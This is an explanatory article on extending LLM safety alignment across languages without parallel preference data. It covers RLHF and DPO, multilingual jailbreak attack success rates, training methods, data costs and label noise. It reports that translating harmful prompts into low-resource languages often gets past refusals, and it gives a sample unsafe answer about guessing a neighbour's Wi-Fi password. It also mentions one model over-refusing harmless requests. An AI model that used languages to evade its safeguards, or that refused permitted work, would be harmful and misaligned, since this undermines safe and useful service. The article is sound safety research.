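# Cross-lingual safety alignment of large language models without parallel preference data

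## Safety preferences and why they weaken outside English

Cross-lingual safety alignment extends a language model's safe behaviour from its training language, usually English, to the other languages it can read and write. Developers collect most of their safety data in English, but the models answer in dozens of languages. A request that a model declines in English may get a full and dangerous reply in Swahili or Bengali. Developers cannot repeat the English training in every language because most languages lack the data for it.

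A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which contains far more of some languages than others. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. This normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good example answers, followed by preference training, where it learns which of two answers is better. Developers teach most refusals during post-training.

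### Preference pairs

A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked preferred and one marked dispreferred. In safety training the preferred answer is the safe one. Here is a mild pair in English and in Swahili:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How can I use my neighbour's Wi-Fi without him knowing? | Ninawezaje kutumia Wi-Fi ya jirani yangu bila yeye kujua? |
| Preferred | I can't help you with that. You could ask your neighbour for the password. | Siwezi kukusaidia kwa hilo. Unaweza kumwomba jirani yako akupe neno la siri. |
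| Dispreferred | Start by trying passwords that many people use. | Anza kwa kujaribu maneno ya siri ambayo watu wengi hutumia. |

The two columns together are parallel preference data, meaning the same pair in several languages, matched item by item. Real safety datasets have the same format and cover topics such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. Developers like pairs partly because comparative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out.

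### RLHF and DPO

To learn from pairs, one needs some assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

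Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer ("w" for winner), $y_l$ is the dispreferred one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. DPO relies on the fact that adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, normally a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

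$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The loss falls as the reward model scores preferred answers further above dispreferred ones.

In the second stage the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the scores:

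$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can start producing text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse into giving one high-scoring answer to every prompt. But if every pair in $\mathcal{D}$ is English, Swahili answers are unlike the reward model's training data from the first step, and keeping the language model close to its starting point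 doesn't fix that.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

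$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the language model:

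$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction in $s_\theta$ compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was before training. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the logarithm is zero for both answers and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training makes the safe answer about 150 times more likely than before and the unsafe one about 150 times less likely, the logarithms are roughly +5 and −5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ is then about 1, and the loss drops to about 0.31. The reference model in the denominator keeps the KL constraint in place, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

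Each DPO update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A swapped label (label noise) therefore pushes the model in the wrong direction, and a garbled translation (translation noise) pushes it towards or away from garbled text.

Both methods train on the wording of a pair, with no separate term for its meaning. Training on an English pair changes the probability of particular English strings, and it affects Swahili only because the same parameters process both languages. The effect therefore depends on how much the model's internal processing of an English prompt overlaps with its processing of the Swahili equivalent. In practice, this overlap is substantial but uneven.

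### Dominant and target languages, translation, attack success

The dominant language is the one in which a model is best aligned. A target language is one to which developers want to extend the model's safety behaviour, and a low-resource language is one with little digital text for training. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical grouping, with English, Chinese and Japanese as high-resource languages, Korean and Arabic as medium-resource, and Bengali and Swahili as low-resource. English is the dominant language of two of the models in the study, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the paper names both English and Chinese.

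When preference pairs are missing in a target language, researchers usually create them by machine translation. Zhao and colleagues translated the prompt and both answers of 100 English pairs into each target language with Google Translate. This costs very little and produces perfectly parallel data, but the data includes any errors the translator introduces.

The standard measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a model fails to handle safely. A second language model usually judges the responses, and papers differ on whether an unintelligible answer counts as a failure. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has to be measured separately because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

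### How large the gap is now

*All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety benchmark, was among the first works to show that widely used models answer less safely in other languages than in English. This gap is now generally accepted. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that studies consistently find models significantly more vulnerable in low-resource languages. The newest measurements, however, are less consistent.

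The broadest of them comes from ETH Zurich. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on prompts derived from two English collections of harmful requests, HarmBench (60 languages) and WildGuardMix (44 languages). The figures are ASR in per cent:

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
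|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Olmo shows the clearest drop in safety outside English: it gave no unsafe responses to HarmBench's English prompts, but responded unsafely to about one in seven after translation. Llama 3.3 was safer after translation on both collections. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS rarely failed in any language on average, though GPT-OSS also refused 32% and 45% of the harmless requests that the team built to match the harmful ones. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the true over-refusal rate is probably lower. The table's English columns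 show results for the original prompts, while the translated columns average over reworded variants with new details filled in, so some of each difference may come from the rewording.

For Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, the measured gap between English and other languages depends on the test. Zhao and colleagues asked it 100 translated questions and found an attack success rate (ASR) of 9% in English, 15% in Arabic, 22% in Chinese, 50% in Korean, 55% in Bengali and 57% in Swahili. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages, or 9.3%, with Swahili at 10.7%. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports an ASR 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, which the paper attributes to the model's poor comprehension of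 Yoruba. Part of the variation between studies comes from scoring, since Zhao and colleagues count an irrelevant answer as a successful attack.

I would not lean hard on any single figure here.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a rate of 0% for English, but the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Its highest rate, 24% for Yoruba on one subset, is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked. The *Translational Note* also compares its 9.3% with the 79% that Yong and colleagues measured on GPT-4 in late 2023, and attributes the difference to two more years of multilingual safety training. That explanation is plausible, but the two figures come from different models and prompts.

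Poor comprehension does not explain every result. In the African-language study, GPT-4o Mini's attack success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate in both Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin stayed within a few points of its English rate.

### Separating the causes

A raw ASR combines the effects of a weak model, a hard prompt, a language the model handles badly and a poor translation. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects with item response theory, a statistical method used in standardised school tests. They treated models as the students and prompts as the exam questions.

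The prompts came from MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The study tested 61 configurations of closed models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), ten times per prompt, for about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and its safe-or-unsafe judgments matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time on a sample of 300. The 61 configurations are 16 base models at various sampling settings, so they provide far fewer than 61 independent cases.

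The statistical model gives the probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$:

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

The letters $\theta$ and $\beta$ have new meanings here. $\theta_j$ is the general robustness of model $j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is its adjustment for language $L$. $\beta_i$ is the hardness of prompt $i$ in English, $\gamma_L$ is the overall difficulty of language $L$, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of prompt $i$ in that language. $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

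In an invented example with $\alpha = 2$, $\theta = 1$ and $\beta = -0.5$, the model responds safely in English with probability $\sigma(3)$, about 95%. If the values for Swahili are $\delta = -0.1$, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.6$, the probability falls to $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. The largest part of the fall comes from $\tau$, which is specific to the prompt.

Without constraints, the fit could shift difficulty between $\gamma$ and $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a prior that shrinks most $\tau$ values towards zero but lets a few stay far from it.

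In Javanese and Swahili, 44% and 34% of prompts had a gap larger than the general language effect, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were mostly for weapons and concrete crimes such as theft, with smaller gaps for discrimination and other abstract harms. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, refusing a prompt on one run and complying on the next, so running each prompt only once can give misleading results.

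Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in $\tau$, although bad translations did produce some of the most extreme cases. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming up a car, and "drugs" in another prompt became "medicine". Native speakers also reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. A sample of 30 prompts makes this suggestive at most, and Zhang and colleagues treat it that way.

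Contrary to the usual pattern, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. According to a stronger claim in the body of the paper, English was their worst language of all ten. The 22 comprise all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Pooled over the Grok configurations, ASR was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Incomprehension does not explain this difference, because only 2.2% of the Grok responses in the audit showed a failure to understand the language, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

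The reversal holds up in some respects. It appears in 6 of the 16 base models when each counts once, and in 19 to 22 configurations whichever language serves as the reference. A check on XSafety again found 22 reversals, among 53 configurations, but eight GPT configurations were new and eight Grok configurations no longer reversed. Which models reverse therefore depends partly on the prompts. DeepSeek also failed on only about 3% of prompts overall, which leaves little room for a large difference between languages. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the reversal occurs. They tested no open models, though the Llama 3.3 figures from ETH Zurich also suggest a reversal.

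For most of the models researchers try to repair, English is still the safest language or close to it. But this needs checking for each model before using its English behaviour as the pattern for its other languages.

### The price of human preference pairs

The natural way to improve safety in languages where it is weak is to do more preference training in them, and translation is a cheap way to get the data. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports an early trial using translations of HH-RLHF, a large English set of preference pairs. Both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF reduced harmful answers when the training language was high-resource, but brought little or no improvement when it was low-resource.

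Pairs that native speakers write and judge would avoid the translator's errors, but collecting them would be expensive. *CARE* (2025), a project on cultural preferences, paid native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese 18 dollars an hour. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's platform for collecting votes between model answers, aims for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. At *CARE*'s rate, if a careful judgement took five minutes, wages for 20,000 judgements would be about 30,000 dollars per language, or 1.8 million for 60 languages. Recruitment, training and checking would add to that. A large laboratory could afford this, but most university groups could not.

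Finding annotators is harder. In the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, 12.9% of annotators were in China and 7.1% in South Korea, compared with 0.6% each in Kenya and Nigeria. *IndoPref* (2025), a human-labelled set for Indonesian, lists its small number of annotators as a limitation, even though Indonesian is widely spoken. Safety work narrows the pool further because annotators have to read and judge harmful material.

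Researchers also cannot count on reusing one another's data. *CAPO* (2025) reports that several earlier multilingual preference datasets had not been released. It instead used machine translations with human corrections, treating the corrected version as preferred and the raw one as dispreferred. These pairs reflect human judgments of accuracy and fluency, but not of safety.

Neuwinger and colleagues add that recruiting native speakers is slow compared with the pace of new model releases, and that language models often refuse to translate or generate harmful prompts. Their own project covers 60 languages, and they gathered 600 human judgements in 11 of them to check its prompts.

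## What "without parallel preference data" means

Training data are *paired* when each prompt comes with a safe answer and an unsafe one, and *parallel* when the same item exists in several languages. These properties are easy to confuse. Parallel preference data have both, but many datasets have only one.

PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of Zhao and colleagues' 100 pairs, is paired but only in English. MultiJail is parallel, with prompts in ten languages, but it has no answers to pair.

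Researchers use the word "pair" for different things, which causes some of the confusion. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) translated 802 English jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) and their safe answers into other languages. They call the result a "paired corpus" although it has no unsafe answers, and each pair is an English item and its translation. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "pair-wise" alignment to mean matching one language with another.

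Taken literally, "without parallel preference data" excludes only preference data whose items match across languages. If a company paid native speakers to write preference pairs in Swahili, Korean and Bengali, with each group working independently, the data would be very expensive but not parallel. It is more useful to ask which target-language text a method trains on, and who or what produced that text.

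### Six levels of supervision

The table uses the Wi-Fi request from the previous section as its example, with Swahili as the target language. It is ordered from most to least target-language supervision.

| Level | English text in the training file | Swahili text in the training file |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs in each language | None needed | "Ninawezaje kutumia Wi-Fi ya jirani yangu…?", with "Siwezi kukusaidia…" preferred to "Anza kwa kujaribu…"; Swahili speakers wrote or checked the text and chose the safer answer |
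| Machine-translated pairs | "How can I use my neighbour's Wi-Fi…?", with "I can't help you…" preferred to "Start by trying…" | The same prompt and both answers, as the translator rendered them |
| Translated safe answers only | The prompt and "I can't help you…" | "Ninawezaje…?" and "Siwezi kukusaidia…" |
| English pairs with translated prompts | The prompt and both answers | "Ninawezaje…?" |
| Translated prompts, no external answers | The prompt | "Ninawezaje…?" |
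| Nothing in the target language | The prompt and both answers | None |

When preference pairs are machine-translated from English into Swahili, nobody judges the Swahili answers. Each translated pair keeps the English pair's label for which answer is safe, even if the translation has turned the refusal into nonsense.

At the "no external answers" level, training still uses answers, but the model writes them itself as it trains, so the developer doesn't have to supply any.

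The items are ordered by how much a developer supplies in the target language, not by quality. A small set of good prompts could well be more useful than a large set of bad translated pairs.

### Placing the methods

DPO and RLHF can sit at several levels because both accept whatever pairs a developer has. DPO belongs on the bottom row if it uses only English pairs, and on the second row if it uses translated pairs. Bu and colleagues ran the English-only version on Qwen2.5 7B, and the share of safe answers on their held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts rose from 53% to 71% in Bengali, but only from 6% to 7% in Swahili.

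Bu and colleagues' method, multilingual consistency (MLC), adds a second loss to the English training that pushes the model to represent a prompt and its translations similarly. It uses English preference pairs and translated prompts. The extra loss also works with supervised fine-tuning, which needs only safe answers in English.

Multilingual self-distillation (MSD) goes further, using a training file that contains only prompts. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer a target-language prompt as it would if it could also see the English version and an instruction to reason in English. The safe behaviour comes from the model's earlier English safety training, and Qin and colleagues name strong English safeguards as a requirement. MSD therefore needs no new preference data, but it still depends on whatever data that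 earlier training used.

A method's level can also change from one language to the next within a single experiment. Qin and colleagues trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in those four languages and six others, including Swahili. None of the methods they trained used Swahili data, not even the DPO baseline, which had full preference pairs in Bengali. Their Swahili results therefore measure zero-shot transfer for all of these methods.

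### Hard cases

MPO is the case most likely to mislead, because it trains on parallel preference data even though Zhao and colleagues contrast it with methods that optimise noisy multilingual preference data directly. Its training set consists of 100 English pairs and their translations into six languages, 700 pairs in all, and they gave the same 700 to DPO and the other baselines. To build each English pair, they gave the model the prompt, kept its refusal as the preferred answer and took the unsafe answer from PKU-SafeRLHF.

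Nobody had to label anything in Swahili or Korean, which saves annotation work. But MPO's loss compares the reward gap in the target language with the English gap for the same item, so each comparison needs a safe and an unsafe answer in both languages. DPO could train on 100 Swahili pairs and 100 unrelated Korean ones, but MPO would also need the English counterpart of every pair. In this respect, MPO depends more on parallel preference data than DPO does. The fair claim for MPO is that noise in the translated pairs does less damage, which is a question for experiments.

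Qin and colleagues ran their MPO baseline on different data. For each prompt, they asked GPT-4o to write one safe and one unsafe answer in the prompt's own language. Only the prompts were translations of one another, so the English and Bengali gaps for one item could come from answers with quite different content. This may have put MPO at a disadvantage, and it is a reason for care when comparing MPO's scores across papers.

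Shared-neuron training, the method in *Who Transfers Safety?*, belongs with the methods that use translated safe answers, since its data are those of supervised fine-tuning on translated refusals. It updates only a small set of the model's internal units, under 0.6% of its parameters, but uses the ordinary loss for imitating example answers. To choose which units to update, the researchers also compare the jailbreak prompts with 1,000 harmless questions that have normal answers.

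A method can have "self-distillation" in its full name and still train on translated answers. In SDRRL, an earlier method that both Qin and colleagues and Bu and colleagues use as a baseline, the model answers in English and a translator turns those answers into the target languages. MSD, which also has the term in its name, skips the translation step.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from individual answers, each marked good or bad. It compares each answer with a baseline computed over the dataset rather than with another answer to the same prompt. The training data could include the Swahili refusal to the Wi-Fi request, marked good, and an unsafe Swahili answer to an unrelated request, marked bad. Such data is easier to collect than matched answers, for instance from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, but training directly in Swahili still requires labelled Swahili answers.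 The experiments covered here didn't use KTO's ability to learn from unpaired data. Zhao and colleagues trained it on their 700 pairs, and Qin and colleagues list it among the methods that require pairs, although they also describe it as learning from unpaired signals.

The next table gives the classification for a language in which a developer trains directly.

| Method | English text | Target-language text | Safe and unsafe answers paired? | Must items match across languages? |
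|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or RLHF, separately in each language | None needed | Prompt, both answers | Yes | No |
| MPO | Prompt, both answers | Prompt, both answers | Yes | Yes |
| KTO | None needed | Prompt, answers marked good or bad | No | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None needed | Prompt, safe answer | No | No |
| SDRRL | Prompt, model's own answer | Translations of these | No | Yes |
| Shared-neuron training | Prompt, safe answer | Translations of these | No | Yes |
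| MLC with DPO | Prompt, both answers | Prompt | In English only | Prompts only |
| MSD | Prompt | Prompt | No | Prompts only |
| DPO or RLHF in English only | Prompt, both answers | None | In English only | No |

Only MPO requires parallel preference data in the strict sense. Four other methods (SDRRL, shared-neuron training, MLC and MSD) require other kinds of parallel data.

### What the data cost

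Qin and colleagues estimated what it would cost to produce the answers for each type of method through the paid interface to GPT-4o:

| Method | Estimated cost | What GPT-4o produces |
|---|---|---|
| Preference methods, including DPO, KTO and MPO | $1,200 | A safe and an unsafe answer to each prompt |
| Supervised fine-tuning | $650 | A safe answer to each prompt |
| SDRRL | $450 | Translations of the model's English answers |
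| MSD | $0 | Nothing |

They also estimate that two methods that involve no training cost nothing or almost nothing. One asks the model to check its own answer, and the other adjusts the model's internal activations as it runs.

The prompts came from XSafety, which has 2,800 of them in each of ten languages. If the $1,200 estimate covers all 2,800 in each of the four training languages, each pair costs about 11 cents. A five-minute human judgement costs $1.50 at *CARE*'s rate, roughly fourteen times as much. The large saving therefore comes from replacing people with a machine. Saving the remaining $1,200 matters much less, and few research groups would choose a method for that alone.

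The quality of the answers is a stronger reason to want a method that doesn't need them. A developer can avoid a per-answer charge by running an open model on its own hardware, and Qin and colleagues tried this by replacing GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B. They then trained the smaller Qwen3-8B, whose average ASR across ten languages was 22.1% before training. DPO lowered it to 18.9% with GPT-4o's answers but only to 21.3% with Qwen3-32B's, so most of the benefit disappeared. MPO lowered it to 9.1% with GPT-4o's answers and 13.0% with Qwen3-32B's. As the paper points out, testing one substitute can't show that all local generators are worse, but it does show that avoiding the per-answer charge can make training less effective.

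MSD's figure of zero leaves out several costs, including the computing time the model needs to generate answers during training. On a single GPU, one pass through the data took 2.1 hours for Llama 3 8B and 3.0 hours for Qwen3-8B, compared with 1.35 and 1.55 hours for DPO. At an assumed rental price of 5 dollars an hour, MSD costs about 4 to 7 dollars more per pass, so this omission hardly matters.

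Training tokens are another way to compare data needs. Bu and colleagues report about 0.59 million for English-only DPO, 1.8 million once MLC adds the translated prompts, and 15 million for MPO. The MPO figure reflects the larger dataset that Bu and colleagues chose, not the 700 pairs that Zhao and colleagues used, which would have to average more than 21,000 tokens each. MPO's minimum need is much lower.

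MSD's count of zero also leaves out the translated prompts, which is the more serious omission. Qin and colleagues could treat these as free because XSafety's creators had already paid for them. Professionals proofread the machine translations twice, and an inspection of a random tenth found more than 99% acceptable. Qin and colleagues warn that poor prompt translations would weaken the method, because the model would reason about one question in English while learning to answer a different one in the target language.

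For a language that XSafety doesn't cover, someone has to produce those prompts. Following Zhao and colleagues' recipe for MPO would mean translating 300 texts: a prompt and two answers for each of 100 items. Matching XSafety for MSD would mean translating 2,800 prompts. Prompts are usually shorter than answers, and MSD might work with fewer of them, but it could still need more proofreading than MPO even though it requires no answers.

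## How noisy labels affect RLHF and DPO

A developer who doesn't proofread translated preference data trains on the translator's mistakes. Preference training is fairly robust to an occasional wrong label, but much less robust to wrong text.

### Four kinds of noise

The Wi-Fi pair from the first section can go wrong in at least four ways:

| Noise | What happens to the pair | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
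| Flipped label | An annotator clicks on the wrong answer, so the tip about guessing passwords counts as preferred | Label |
| Mistranslated prompt | The Swahili question asks how to use a neighbour's radio | Prompt |
| Degraded answer | "Siwezi kukusaidia" (I can't help you) loses its negation and becomes "Naweza kukusaidia" (I can help you) | Answer |
| Judge error | A reward model that handles Swahili poorly scores the fluent tip above a stiffly worded refusal | Label |

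Flipped labels depend least on the language. Annotators misclick in every language, and a translated pair keeps its English label, so the flip rate is the same in every target language. Translation errors occur only in translated data and vary with the language, the translator and the topic. Automatic judges make mistakes in English too, but usually make more in other languages.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes pairwise noise, where the two answers are ranked wrongly, from pointwise noise, where the text itself is poor. A pair can also be uninformative, which earlier noise-robust methods address less explicitly, according to *PLC-DPO* (2026). For example, if both Swahili answers in a pair are gibberish, it would be wrong to label either one as preferred.

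English datasets also contain wrong labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model judged wrong in two of them, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. On both datasets, DPO improved more with the reversed labels than with the originals, which suggests that most of the reversed labels had been wrong.

### What random flips do to a Bradley-Terry fit

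Suppose that people prefer the safe answer with probability $p$, and that each recorded label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair contains. The record can favour the safe answer because the person preferred it and the label survived, or because the person preferred the other answer and the label flipped. The observed preference probability is therefore

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

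With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The ranking survives, because subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

The majority preference stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. At exactly half, the labels contain no information.

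The loss is not the same for all preferences:

| True preference for the better answer | True reward difference | Difference fitted with 20% flips | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

No observed probability can exceed $1-\varepsilon$, so the fitted difference cannot exceed $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, which is 1.39 here. Noise shrinks the fitted difference most for clear-cut preferences, and many safety preferences are clear-cut. In the table, the strongest preference is about 11 times as strong as the weakest without noise, but less than 6 times as strong with it. A reward model trained on such labels will give safety too little weight relative to minor matters of style.

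Flips differ from ordinary disagreement, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for. If $p = 0.9$, one label in ten goes to the less popular answer without anyone making a mistake. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model differed from their noiseless counterparts. Both kinds of label showed the same scaling trend, though the noisy ones fitted it slightly less tightly, and the paper suggests that this noise takes more comparisons to average out. With flips, more comparisons only make the fit converge more precisely on the wrong value, 1.05.

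A difference in label flip rates between languages alone creates a safety gap. If 5% of English labels and 30% of Swahili labels flip, a true reward difference of 2.20 becomes 1.82 in English and 0.66 in Swahili. A reward model that fits both languages well would value the same refusal much less in Swahili, even though English and Swahili speakers agree about it.

### From a weak reward to a weak policy

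The second stage of RLHF trains the model on the shrunken reward. In the exact solution from the first section, the best model multiplies the odds of the safe answer over the unsafe one by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference. With $\beta = 1$, this factor would be 9 for the clean labels but only 2.8 for the noisy ones. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.48 would restore the factor of 9 for the noisy labels.

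But the reward model also has errors from limited data, and these don't shrink with the signal. Suppose it overrates a nonsensical Swahili answer by 1.5 points. With clean labels, this cuts the safe answer's lead from 2.20 to 0.70. With noisy labels, the lead starts at only 1.05, so the nonsensical answer ends up 0.45 ahead. Reinforcement learning then favours the nonsensical answer, and a lower $\beta$ allows the model to move further towards it.

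In DPO, each label acts directly on the language model. Let $m$ be the lead of the safe answer in the DPO loss:

$$m = \beta\, s_\theta(x,y_{\text{safe}}) - \beta\, s_\theta(x,y_{\text{unsafe}})$$

A correctly labelled pair pushes $m$ up with strength $\sigma(-m)$, while a flipped pair pushes it down with strength $\sigma(m)$. Both strengths are 0.5 at the start of training. Once $m$ reaches 2, the correct pair pushes with strength 0.12 and the flipped pair with strength 0.88, about seven times as hard. A flipped pair has the same effect on the loss as a correctly labelled pair that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

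If everyone prefers the safe answer and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels flips, the average push over many similar pairs is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$$

The push reaches zero at $m = \log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, or 1.39 for 20% flips. This is the same ceiling as for the reward model.

### Where the two methods part

This agreement between RLHF and DPO follows from a result in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, where Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that the two methods share an optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds. They also share an optimum when the model doesn't hold, provided that some finite reward fits the preferences best. Random flips help meet this condition because they keep the preference probabilities away from 0 and 1.

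In real datasets, each pair often has only one label, so the observed preference is 0 or 1. Collecting a few more labels doesn't solve this, because if 80% of people prefer an answer, three judges will all choose it about half the time. The Bradley-Terry model can match a unanimous preference only with an infinite reward difference. DPO can produce that difference by driving the losing answer's probability to zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, even when a flipped label has made the refusal the losing answer.

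RLHF is partly protected because developers regularise the reward model. The reward model then underfits, so the differences between its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call this underfitting crucial. To illustrate the problem in DPO, they trained a toy model with three possible answers on one comparison of each pair. DPO put all the probability on the overall winner at every setting of the penalty. The experiment used no language model, and developers can stop DPO early, so it shows a tendency of DPO and not necessarily the result of a typical run.

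A more recent theoretical comparison, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025), instead attributes the difference between RLHF and DPO to coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible answers the training data must include. With linear models and a loss that corrects for flipped labels, label noise enters the error bounds for both methods in the same way. A cautious version of RLHF, which judges each candidate model by its worst plausible reward, only needs data that cover the answers of the model it is compared with. DPO needs data that cover the answers of every model it might produce, which is often far more demanding.

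Data that are mostly in English cover Swahili answers poorly, so the coverage result suggests that DPO is at a disadvantage in low-resource languages. But standard RLHF doesn't include the cautious step, so it may not have an advantage over DPO.

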